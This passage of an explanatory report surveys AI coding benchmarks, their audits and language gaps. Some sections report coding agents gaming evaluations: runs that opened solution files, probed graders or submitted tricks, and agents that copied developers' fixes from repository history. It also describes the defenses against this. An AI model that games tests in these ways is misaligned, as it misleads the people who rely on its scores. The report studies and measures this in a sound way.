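The count of regressions, which are tests that passed before a change and failed after it, is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds.

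### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives an agent a finished program to copy without showing it the source code. The agent can run the original any number of times, read its documentation and see some of the tests. It must write its own version that produces exactly the same output. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters and tools for biology.

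This avoids the vague requests that caused trouble in SWE-bench, because an agent that doesn't know what the program should do in some case can run the original to find out. The setup also removes most of the usual ways to cheat. Agents have no internet access, and the grader runs their code on a separate machine that does not contain the original. A lookup table of known outputs fails because the agent never sees about 34% of the tests. In a trial of these defenses, Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

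*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), which METR funded and helped develop, announced preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In Epoch AI's main example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

According to a footnote, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the task remains unsolved because MirrorCode requires a solution to pass every test. The one failure would hardly matter to a user, since it involved a rarely used command for dates. The estimate of how long a human would take is a bigger weakness, because nobody timed an engineer on the task and the upper end of the estimate is more than eight times the lower end.

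The original programs may also have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorization therefore can't explain all the successes, but Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

The benchmark allows much larger budgets than most. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard covers the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

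Results were much lower on *ProgramBench*, which also asks agents to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, fully solved one of the 200 tasks (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks. The two benchmarks use different programs, tests and scaffolds, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that AI can rebuild some whole programs under some conditions, but not all.

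Even a perfect MirrorCode score would only show that an agent can do an unusual kind of project. In these projects, someone has already decided what the program should do, and the agent can check its work against the original at any time. Most software projects that take weeks offer neither advantage.

### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, but Desai and colleagues estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while agents get two to ten hours. One task is to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running programs on many computers, into another programming language. In others, agents build a chat service like Slack, a C compiler or a faster component for a protein model.

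The grader varies by task because a single set of tests would be a weak check on work of this size. For the compiler, it compares results with those of an established compiler on 896 programs. For the chat service, it runs tests, then an AI agent uses the finished website and judges the interface, and the score is the lower of the two results.

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. None reached a solve rate of 30%. Scores had changed little by September 2026. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that several strong commercial models were still below 40%.

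The average run used 27.2 million tokens, mostly because the scaffold sends the accumulated record back to the model at every step. Some single runs cost hundreds of dollars, and testing all the systems cost tens of thousands of dollars. Runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Among runs of the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Struggling agents often repeated themselves, in one case making the same tool call 877 times in a row.

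Of the 526 failures that the researchers could classify, 41.6% were programs that didn't work and 31.4% were runs that reached the time limit. Agents did not know the time limit, so some that reached it might have submitted something useful if they had known. Nearly all the failed runs showed signs that the agent had checked its work poorly.

### How often agents tried to cheat

Desai and colleagues also had a language model search all 1,300 runs for reward hacking. In 13.8% of runs, the agent did something that looked like an attempt, such as opening a solution file or probing the grader. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that contained a clear trick. The rate of such submissions was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

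None of the 132 tricks earned a passing score, a good result for the defenses, which included testing every task beforehand with an agent instructed to cheat. But the search could only find cheating that left a trace. A trick that fooled the grader and escaped the search would have counted as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

### A new kind of program to build

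A more recent benchmark, *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), reduces the chance that models have memorized the program they are asked to write. It asked 19 models to write a complete scaffold for coding agents, a type of program that has existed for only a few years. The models worked from a document that combined features of 12 existing products. A typical scaffold had about 16,000 lines, nearly all written by the model.

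GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 53.05% of the 328 tests on average over three attempts. The weakest model passed 27.44%. Ge and colleagues count each test separately, but all 19 models would have scored zero under MirrorCode's rule.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Examples | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new issues continuously | SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live | Models have memorized old repairs | Little human checking, and each task ages once it is public |
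| Use copyleft or private code | SWE-Bench Pro | AI companies may train on the answers | Faulty tests, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks |
| Write new solutions | DeepSWE | The answers are in the public history | High cost in expert labor |
| Test other kinds of work | SWE-Lancer, Terminal-Bench | Bug repairs are a narrow sample | Prices measure difficulty poorly, and agents can fool some graders |
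| Test larger or repeated changes | SWE-EVO, SWE-CI | Single repairs hide later damage | The projects are public and all in Python |
| Rebuild whole programs | MirrorCode, ProgramBench | Tasks are short and requests are vague | Models may know the original, and few real projects are so well specified |
| Set very long projects | SWE-Marathon | Tasks are short and graders are weak | Few tasks and high costs |

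Scores on longer tasks are also less precise, because the benchmarks contain fewer tasks. A ten-point lead is about 73 tasks on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, but the equivalent of only two on the 20 tasks of SWE-Marathon. Running each task five times shows how reliably an agent can do those 20 tasks, but gives much less evidence of how it would do on 20 others.

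## Programming languages other than Python

SWE-bench, SWE-EVO and SWE-CI use only Python projects, and the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP are also in Python. Many programmers mainly use other languages, so a high score on these benchmarks may not carry over to their work. JavaScript accounted for 14.3% of activity on GitHub and Java for 13.1%, according to figures in *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022).

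### Why the builders chose Python

Machine-learning researchers built most of the early benchmarks, and Python is the language they know best. According to Cassano and colleagues, it is also the best represented language in the training data of code models. Python programs are also easy to grade, because they run without a separate compilation step and a few standard tools install most projects and run their tests. The SWE-bench team had plenty of popular, well-tested Python projects to choose from.

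Benchmarks in other languages take more work to build than those in Python. Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) had to set up the environments for the projects in *SWE-PolyBench* by hand, because each language has its own tools for installing and testing software. Kabir, who built SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, discarded about 30% of the candidate projects because they would not build on an ordinary computer or took too long to build or test.

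### One problem in 19 languages

MultiPL-E translates HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages, including JavaScript, C++, Lua and Racket. It uses a separate compiler for each language, typically about 200 lines long. The compilers are short because they translate only the function's first line, the description, the tests and any types, while the model being tested writes the solution.

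Here is a HumanEval problem with a shortened description and two of its 12 tests, followed by a Rust version that follows MultiPL-E's rules:

```python
def lsi(lst):
    """Return (a, b), where a is the largest negative integer and
    b the smallest positive integer in the list. Use None if there
    is no such integer."""
```

assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
assert lsi([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]) == (-2, 1)
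```

```rust
/// Return (a, b), where a is the largest negative integer and
/// b the smallest positive integer in the vector. Use None if
/// there is no such integer.
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)

assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
assert_eq!(lsi(vec![1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), (Some(-2), Some(1)));
```

A Rust function must declare its types, so its first line shows that either number may be missing and that any number present appears inside `Some`. The tests check the same behavior in both languages, but the two versions differ in difficulty. Python's `max` function raises an error when there is nothing to compare, and an answer by OpenAI's Codex model failed the first test because it mishandled this case. Rust's equivalent returns `None`, as the problem requires.

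Translation also leaves out much of what makes languages different. Programmers use Rust and C++ for operating systems and Bash for short scripts, but the translated benchmarks give every language the same interview-style exercises. Cassano and colleagues consider this the main weakness of their method. Memory management hardly matters in these exercises, because the functions only receive and return simple values. C, in which programmers reserve and free memory by hand, is missing because it has no natural equivalent of Python's lists and dictionaries. In some typed languages, up to five HumanEval problems are also left out because they use types the language can't express.

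The 2022 version of Codex solved 45.9% of the Python problems in HumanEval with one attempt. It did about as well in C++, JavaScript, Scala and TypeScript, and worse in the other 14 languages. On MBPP, it did best in Python. Small differences between languages mean little because they depend on how the problems were translated from Python. For example, the program that translates problems into Perl adds lines that name the function's inputs, and removing them cut Codex's score by 8 points.

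Two similar benchmarks appeared at about the same time. HumanEval-X is a hand translation of HumanEval into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. Amazon's MBXP covers 13 languages, but its prompts include the same tests used to score the model.

### Real projects in several languages

Three benchmarks from 2025 apply the SWE-bench method to other languages.

| Benchmark | Languages and tasks | How the builders checked the tasks |
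|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2,132 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++ | 68 expert annotators curated the tasks, and people rated their difficulty on three levels |
| SWE-PolyBench | 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python, 165 in Java | The team ran the tests before and after the reference patch, but nobody reviewed the tests' quality |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust | Kabir rejected vague issues and unfair tests, then built and tested each task by hand |

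All three found lower scores outside Python. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports that models did well on Python issues but had limited success in carrying this over to other languages. The leaderboard of Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench* gives scores by language for the same systems. All but the first of these used Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| System | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
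| Amazon Q Developer Agent | 31.2% | 26.7% | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| Aider | 24.1% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| SWE-agent | 24.1% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Agentless | 20.1% | 10.9% | 7.2% | 4.7% |

Python's lead over JavaScript and TypeScript is too large to be chance. Its lead over Java is less certain because Python and Java have fewer than 200 tasks each. For Amazon's own agent, Python leads Java by 4.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 5.

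Kabir compared SWE-bench Multilingual, which has no Python tasks, with SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the Multilingual tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 63% of Verified. Its Multilingual results varied widely by language, from 29% for C and C++ to 53% for Java and 58% for Rust, which is close to its Python score.

With about 43 tasks per language, a single project can change the ranking. Of the 42 Go tasks, 14 come from Caddy, a web server, and the agent solved only two of those. The agent solved 31% of all the Go tasks, but 39% of those from other projects.

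### The gap in 2026

Developers still use SWE-bench Multilingual. For example, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes running the benchmark with mini-SWE-agent. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent comparison between languages in *PolyCodeEval*. They removed code from 58 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++, and had AI systems write it again. The tasks range from single functions to whole projects.

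At the function level, GPT-5.4 was tested alone and with RepoCoder, a 2023 method that searches the project for related code, drafts an answer and uses the draft to search again. The table shows the share of functions that passed every test.

| Language | Functions | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 252 | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| JavaScript | 538 | 55.0% | 77.3% |
| C++ | 836 | 52.4% | 78.5% |
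| Go | 464 | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| Java | 234 | 33.3% | 65.4% |

Python had the lowest score with RepoCoder and the second lowest without it. It also came last when coding agents had to write a complete file, although there were only 13 Python files. OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex, fully solved eight, and Anthropic's Claude Code solved two. When the agents had to write whole projects from a description, each solved one of the 13 Python projects and four of the 11 Java projects. Python was no longer last when the agents also received an outline of the project's files and interfaces.

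These results are good evidence that current models have no general advantage in Python, but much weaker evidence that Python has become the hardest language. All the Python tasks come from 13 projects, and a few difficult ones could lower every Python score.

The tests may also be stricter in some languages than in others. The original Java tests ran only 31.3% of the code on average, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests for projects with low coverage. GPT-5.4's Java functions that compiled passed 99% of their tests on average, compared with 84% for Python functions that got as far as testing. This is partly because the Java compiler catches many mistakes before the tests start, but the Java tests may also be easier to pass.

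### Training data, tasks or tools?

In MultiPL-E, all three models had their best HumanEval results in the most popular group of languages. This broadly fits the explanation that models score lower outside Python mainly because they have less training data in other languages. The 2022 Codex model often answered Racket problems with Markdown. Cassano and colleagues suspect that it had seen little Racket and mistook the usual first line of a Racket file for a Markdown heading. But Codex did well in Lua, which accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity.

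A programming language's popularity is a poor predictor of how well models do on real projects in that language. JavaScript had more GitHub activity than any other language that MultiPL-E translates into, yet its scores were low in both SWE-PolyBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. Rust accounted for 1.1% of activity and had the highest score in SWE-bench Multilingual. GitHub activity is only a rough measure of how much training data exists for each language, since most companies do not publish what they train on.

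MultiPL-E is a better test because it uses the same problems in every language. The 2022 Codex model solved about as many HumanEval problems in JavaScript and TypeScript as in Python. In SWE-PolyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about half as many tasks in those two languages as in Python, even with the best of its three scaffolds. The newer model was probably at least as good at JavaScript as Codex, so most of the SWE-PolyBench gap probably came from the tasks or the scaffolds. However, HumanEval's short functions don't test whether a model can use a language's libraries and build tools.

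Differences between tasks can be large enough to produce such gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, but at most 24% on the Python tasks in SWE-PolyBench, which come from other projects. The scaffolds differed too, but this drop of at least 25 points within Python is larger than the 20-point gap between Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Verified's tasks were also strictly reviewed, which is another reason to expect higher scores there.

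Differences in task difficulty are hard to correct for afterwards. In SWE-PolyBench, Aider solved 17.7% of tasks that required changes to one file and 8.0% of those that required changes to three. The Java tasks needed changes to the most files on average, yet all four systems did better on them than on the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. The size of the whole project may matter more, since the average TypeScript project had 8,946 files and the average Python project had 1,928.

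Tasks that look alike can have different requirements. *Beyond Surface Metrics* (Eun, 2026) matched 1,177 pairs of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and the Java part of SWE-PolyBench by type, number of files and approximate number of changed lines. In 57.4% of the pairs, the tasks had no required conditions in common. For example, two bug fixes in Open Library each changed about 28 lines in one file, but one concerned the links between authors and editions and the other text encoding. Eun labelled the conditions without a second reviewer, and different conditions don't necessarily make a task harder. Still, matching by patch size is not enough to make tasks from two languages comparable. The human difficulty ratings in Multi-SWE-bench are a better basis.

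The effect of scaffolds is easier to isolate, because researchers can change the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. In SWE-PolyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24.1% in Python with both Aider and SWE-agent, but in JavaScript it scored 12.6% with Aider and 6.5% with SWE-agent.

Many scaffolds were designed for Python. The original Agentless used a Python-only tool to find the functions it needed to change, and Rashid and colleagues had to replace it. With the replacement, Agentless found 61% of the relevant files in Python but only 30% in Java, where SWE-agent found 52%. SWE-agent needed a recent version of Python inside every test environment, and the team could only partly resolve the conflicts this caused in 129 tasks. These conflicts can't explain the JavaScript result, because even if all 129 tasks had been in JavaScript, solving them at Aider's rate would have added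 only 1.6 points.

PolyCodeEval shows that scaffolds still affect some languages more than others. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex agent produced successful builds for 25 of the 45 projects outside Python, while ChatDev, a scaffold in which several AI agents divide up the design, coding and testing, produced 15. Both produced successful builds for 12 of the 13 Python projects. This comparison favors Python because many mistakes that stop a C++ or Java project from building only appear in Python when the program runs. The function-level results avoid this problem because they count only code that passes every test. RepoCoder added 22 to 32 points in the other four languages and nothing in Python. As a result, Java went from 9 points below Python to 23 points above it, with the same model and tasks.

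None of these experiments isolates the effect of training data. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two versions of a model with different amounts of data in one language, then test both on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Training data for this experiment is becoming easier to get. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a method for collecting repair tasks in many languages, on a much larger scale than a benchmark needs.

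## Audits of the repository benchmarks and reviews by maintainers

In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and judged many of their tasks unfair. If nobody could pass those tasks, the best possible scores would be about 84% on Verified and 70% on Pro, but models have scored well above both. Other researchers have found that benchmarks can also be too lenient, for example by giving credit for patches that pass every test but that a project's maintainers would not accept.

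### Narrow and wide tests

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

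In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details of the developers' own solution. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to include the data types that programmers write in their code. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the user's request doesn't mention. A patch that draws correct diagrams without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

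Another 26 tasks have what OpenAI calls wide tests, which check for behavior that the task description leaves out. For example, the algebra program SymPy has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that looks for numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` did not return 0, although 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues with the function. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues, so models often failed even after making the requested repair.

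The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 difficult tasks. Unfair tests can cause a model to fail, so they are more common among tasks that models failed than in the whole benchmark. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 41%, but models did so in 2024. The 82 tasks behind that figure make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated in 2025.

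### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI was also unlikely to find overly lenient tests in the tasks it chose, because o3 would usually have passed tasks with such tests. Other researchers looked for lenient tests by examining patches that had passed.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two studies of wrong patches that passed the tests. Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches that GPT-4 had written in the SWE-agent scaffold and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. A later study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) links the 7.8% figure to SWE-bench's practice of running only the test files that the developers changed.

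*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports a higher rate for the 30 best systems on the official leaderboard. It uses results from SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for the benchmark. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median system's patches that had passed the original tests, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across systems. At the median rate, a score of 78% would drop to about 64%. The paper assumes that the stricter tests are always right, but some of them may reject valid patches.

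Aleithan and colleagues also built SWE-Bench+, a revised benchmark designed to avoid problems whose solution appears in the issue itself or in the model's training data.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the idea that Django had perhaps added such an option in version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model then wrote it. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes, as a human Django user might. Removing SWE-bench's own files from the training data would not have prevented the model from learning about the option this way.

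OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 knew the answers and could try different approaches over 15 turns, while another model checked that it had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example of strong recall for each model:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a task about usernames. It produced details of the issue and a patch with the correct new pattern and line numbers.
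- GPT-5.2 received the task ID and part of the issue's title. It recalled the right condition for a Django login function, but put it several lines too early, where it would block valid logins on sites that identify users by something other than the standard username.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID and a short description of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and quoted four lines of code with the comment above them.

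The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained almost no information. The Claude example is weaker than it looks because Astropy's developers fixed the issue by deleting the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines appear in every earlier copy of the program and in the code that a model receives with the task, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized. The examples show that some solutions were in the training data of models from three companies, but not how much this raised the scores.

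When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it examined how memorized patches affected the scores. It had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. That model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks, using stricter and looser cutoffs. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview's gains remained at every cutoff. This is good evidence that copying whole solutions did not produce the gains. It is weaker evidence against the effect of remembering small facts, such as the name `edit_only`, because these can decide whether a patch passes but leave little copied text to find.

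### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro partly because the same kind of questioning had produced fewer and milder signs of memorization. No model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of an audit published on 8 July 2026.

OpenAI first used an automatic filter on the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 as possibly faulty based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and OpenAI counted 249 as broken from their labels (34.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

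Tests that were too narrow or too wide were common again. OpenAI also found misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

The true number of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they saw. They had to form their own opinion first, but could then read the filter's analysis before choosing a label.

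OpenAI also had a commercial reason to criticize the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out alongside OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was well ahead on SWE-Bench Pro at the time. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 58.6%. This motive does not make the audit wrong, and the space example is plainly a fault.

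On its page for SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI does not respond to the audit. Deng and colleagues describe a check there in which people confirm that the tests are relevant and give stable results, but a test can meet both conditions and still reject a good patch. The second version of the benchmark, from September, has 89 fewer public tasks than the first. This reduction is less than half the number of tasks OpenAI considered broken, though Scale AI may have repaired others.

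### Fixes copied from the project's history

A more direct problem with SWE-Bench Pro was that agents could copy the developers' fix from the version history in their workspaces.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, searched agents' logs for this behavior. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve found it in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, while most other models ignored the history. Datacurve benefits if people lose trust in SWE-Bench Pro, but the Center for AI Safety also found the loophole.

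For this reason, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Part of that increase may come from differences between the two benchmarks' tasks.

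Epoch AI closes the loophole in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all repository history after the date of the issue and blocking network access.

### Scores above the ceiling

Mythos Preview scored well above the ceiling implied by the 82 flawed tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored even higher, at 95.5%, according to R&D World.

The table below compares scores with ceilings for both benchmarks. The last column assumes that the model passed every task outside the flawed group. If it failed any of those, it must have passed more flawed tasks than the column shows.

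| Benchmark and audit | Flawed tasks | Ceiling if all were impossible | Score | Fewest flawed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) | About 52 |
| Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 95.5% (Mythos 5) | About 60 |
| Pro, agents' review | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | 56 |
| Pro, engineers' review | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | 105 |

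Part of the discrepancy on SWE-Bench Pro arises because OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes those whose tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The agents placed 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers placed 9.4%. If these tasks aren't counted as broken, the ceiling rises to 76.7% or 75.4%, and Mythos 5 would have had to pass only 26 or 36 unfair tasks to reach its score. Lenient tests can't explain the scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same way, because OpenAI's main complaint about the 82 tasks was that they were too hard to pass.

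Models could have passed some of the tests by memorizing the developers' fix, or by copying it from the repository's history where the evaluation left that history accessible. That fix always passes the developers' tests, even when the tests are unfair.

A good programmer can also guess some of the hidden requirements. In the Pylint task, the tests import `get_annotation` from the same file as a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that followed the project's naming style might choose the right name. It would also have to put the function in the right file and make it return the right kind of result. Such guessing is a real skill, since programmers are expected to follow a project's conventions, but even a skilled programmer could not guess the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning that led OpenAI to exclude a task in 2024.

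The reviewers may also have been too strict, because they grouped extremely difficult tasks, which a strong model can pass, with impossible ones. A small check by METR also suggests this. METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the maintainers considered the patch valid for only one issue. This is weak evidence, because METR did not choose the patches at random, many failed patches are wrong, and a test can be unfair even if nobody has yet submitted a valid patch that it rejects.

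Mythos 5 passed at least 73% of the 82 flawed tasks, so most of them were possible for a model with its knowledge. It is still unknown how much of that knowledge was memory of the fixes. A list of the flawed tasks each model passed would help answer this, because passing a test for an arbitrary string suggests memory, while a model may pass a test for a predictable name just by reading the surrounding code. Until this is known, the 83.6% is better read as an estimate of how much of the benchmark is fair than as the highest score possible without memory of the fixes.

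### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test checks only how a program behaves, so METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review patches as they would in their normal work. They reviewed 47 human patches and 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The model patches were for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

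To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, the rate at which the maintainers accepted human patches. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. The adjustment narrowed the average gap between the models' test pass rates and acceptance rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

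METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The averages imply slightly less, about 42%. The size of the adjustment is also uncertain, because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches and has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which METR's error ranges leave out. Shifting the 68% by one standard error in either direction would put the gap between about 20 and 27 points, so the conclusion that there is a large gap still holds.

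The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had passed the tests but did not resolve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches worked and had problems only with code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models of its time.

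The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores matters for forecasts based on time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person 50 minutes when graded by tests, but only half of those that take 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. METR also checked whether the gap was widening. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

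METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments from a maintainer. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient in that respect. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about models such as Mythos 5.

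### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to grade code automatically as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading rules, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more from the code.

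Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging the patch. If the patch fails any blocker it scores zero, and otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Ordinary tests and a language model check many of the criteria, and Lu and colleagues added three less common methods:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the fault.
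- It checks whether the patch stays within set limits, such as which files it may change and how many lines it may add.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This is meant to prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task.

In one task, the agent must add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for all warnings. This simplified example shows an accepted way to print a warning of two lines, followed by the way that Claude Opus 4.8 usually chose:

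```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text. But if the developers later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version would send only half of the message there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, so Opus 4.8 got no credit. The objection is reasonable, but in a normal review the maintainer would leave one comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a minute.

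In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, a subset called Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond. Scores soon rose, and Tech Jack Solutions cites a figure of 29.3% on Diamond from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.

Some caution is warranted because Cognition sells a coding agent and tests it on its own benchmark, FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues say in one place that 81% fewer wrong patches pass on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

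The announcement also gives no score for human programmers. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected almost a third of the human-written ones, even though their own projects had already accepted them. Skilled contributors might therefore fail many of FrontierCode's blockers on a first attempt. Diamond, like OpenAI's 138 tasks, is also a selection of the hardest tasks, so it is likely to include a high share of unfair ones.

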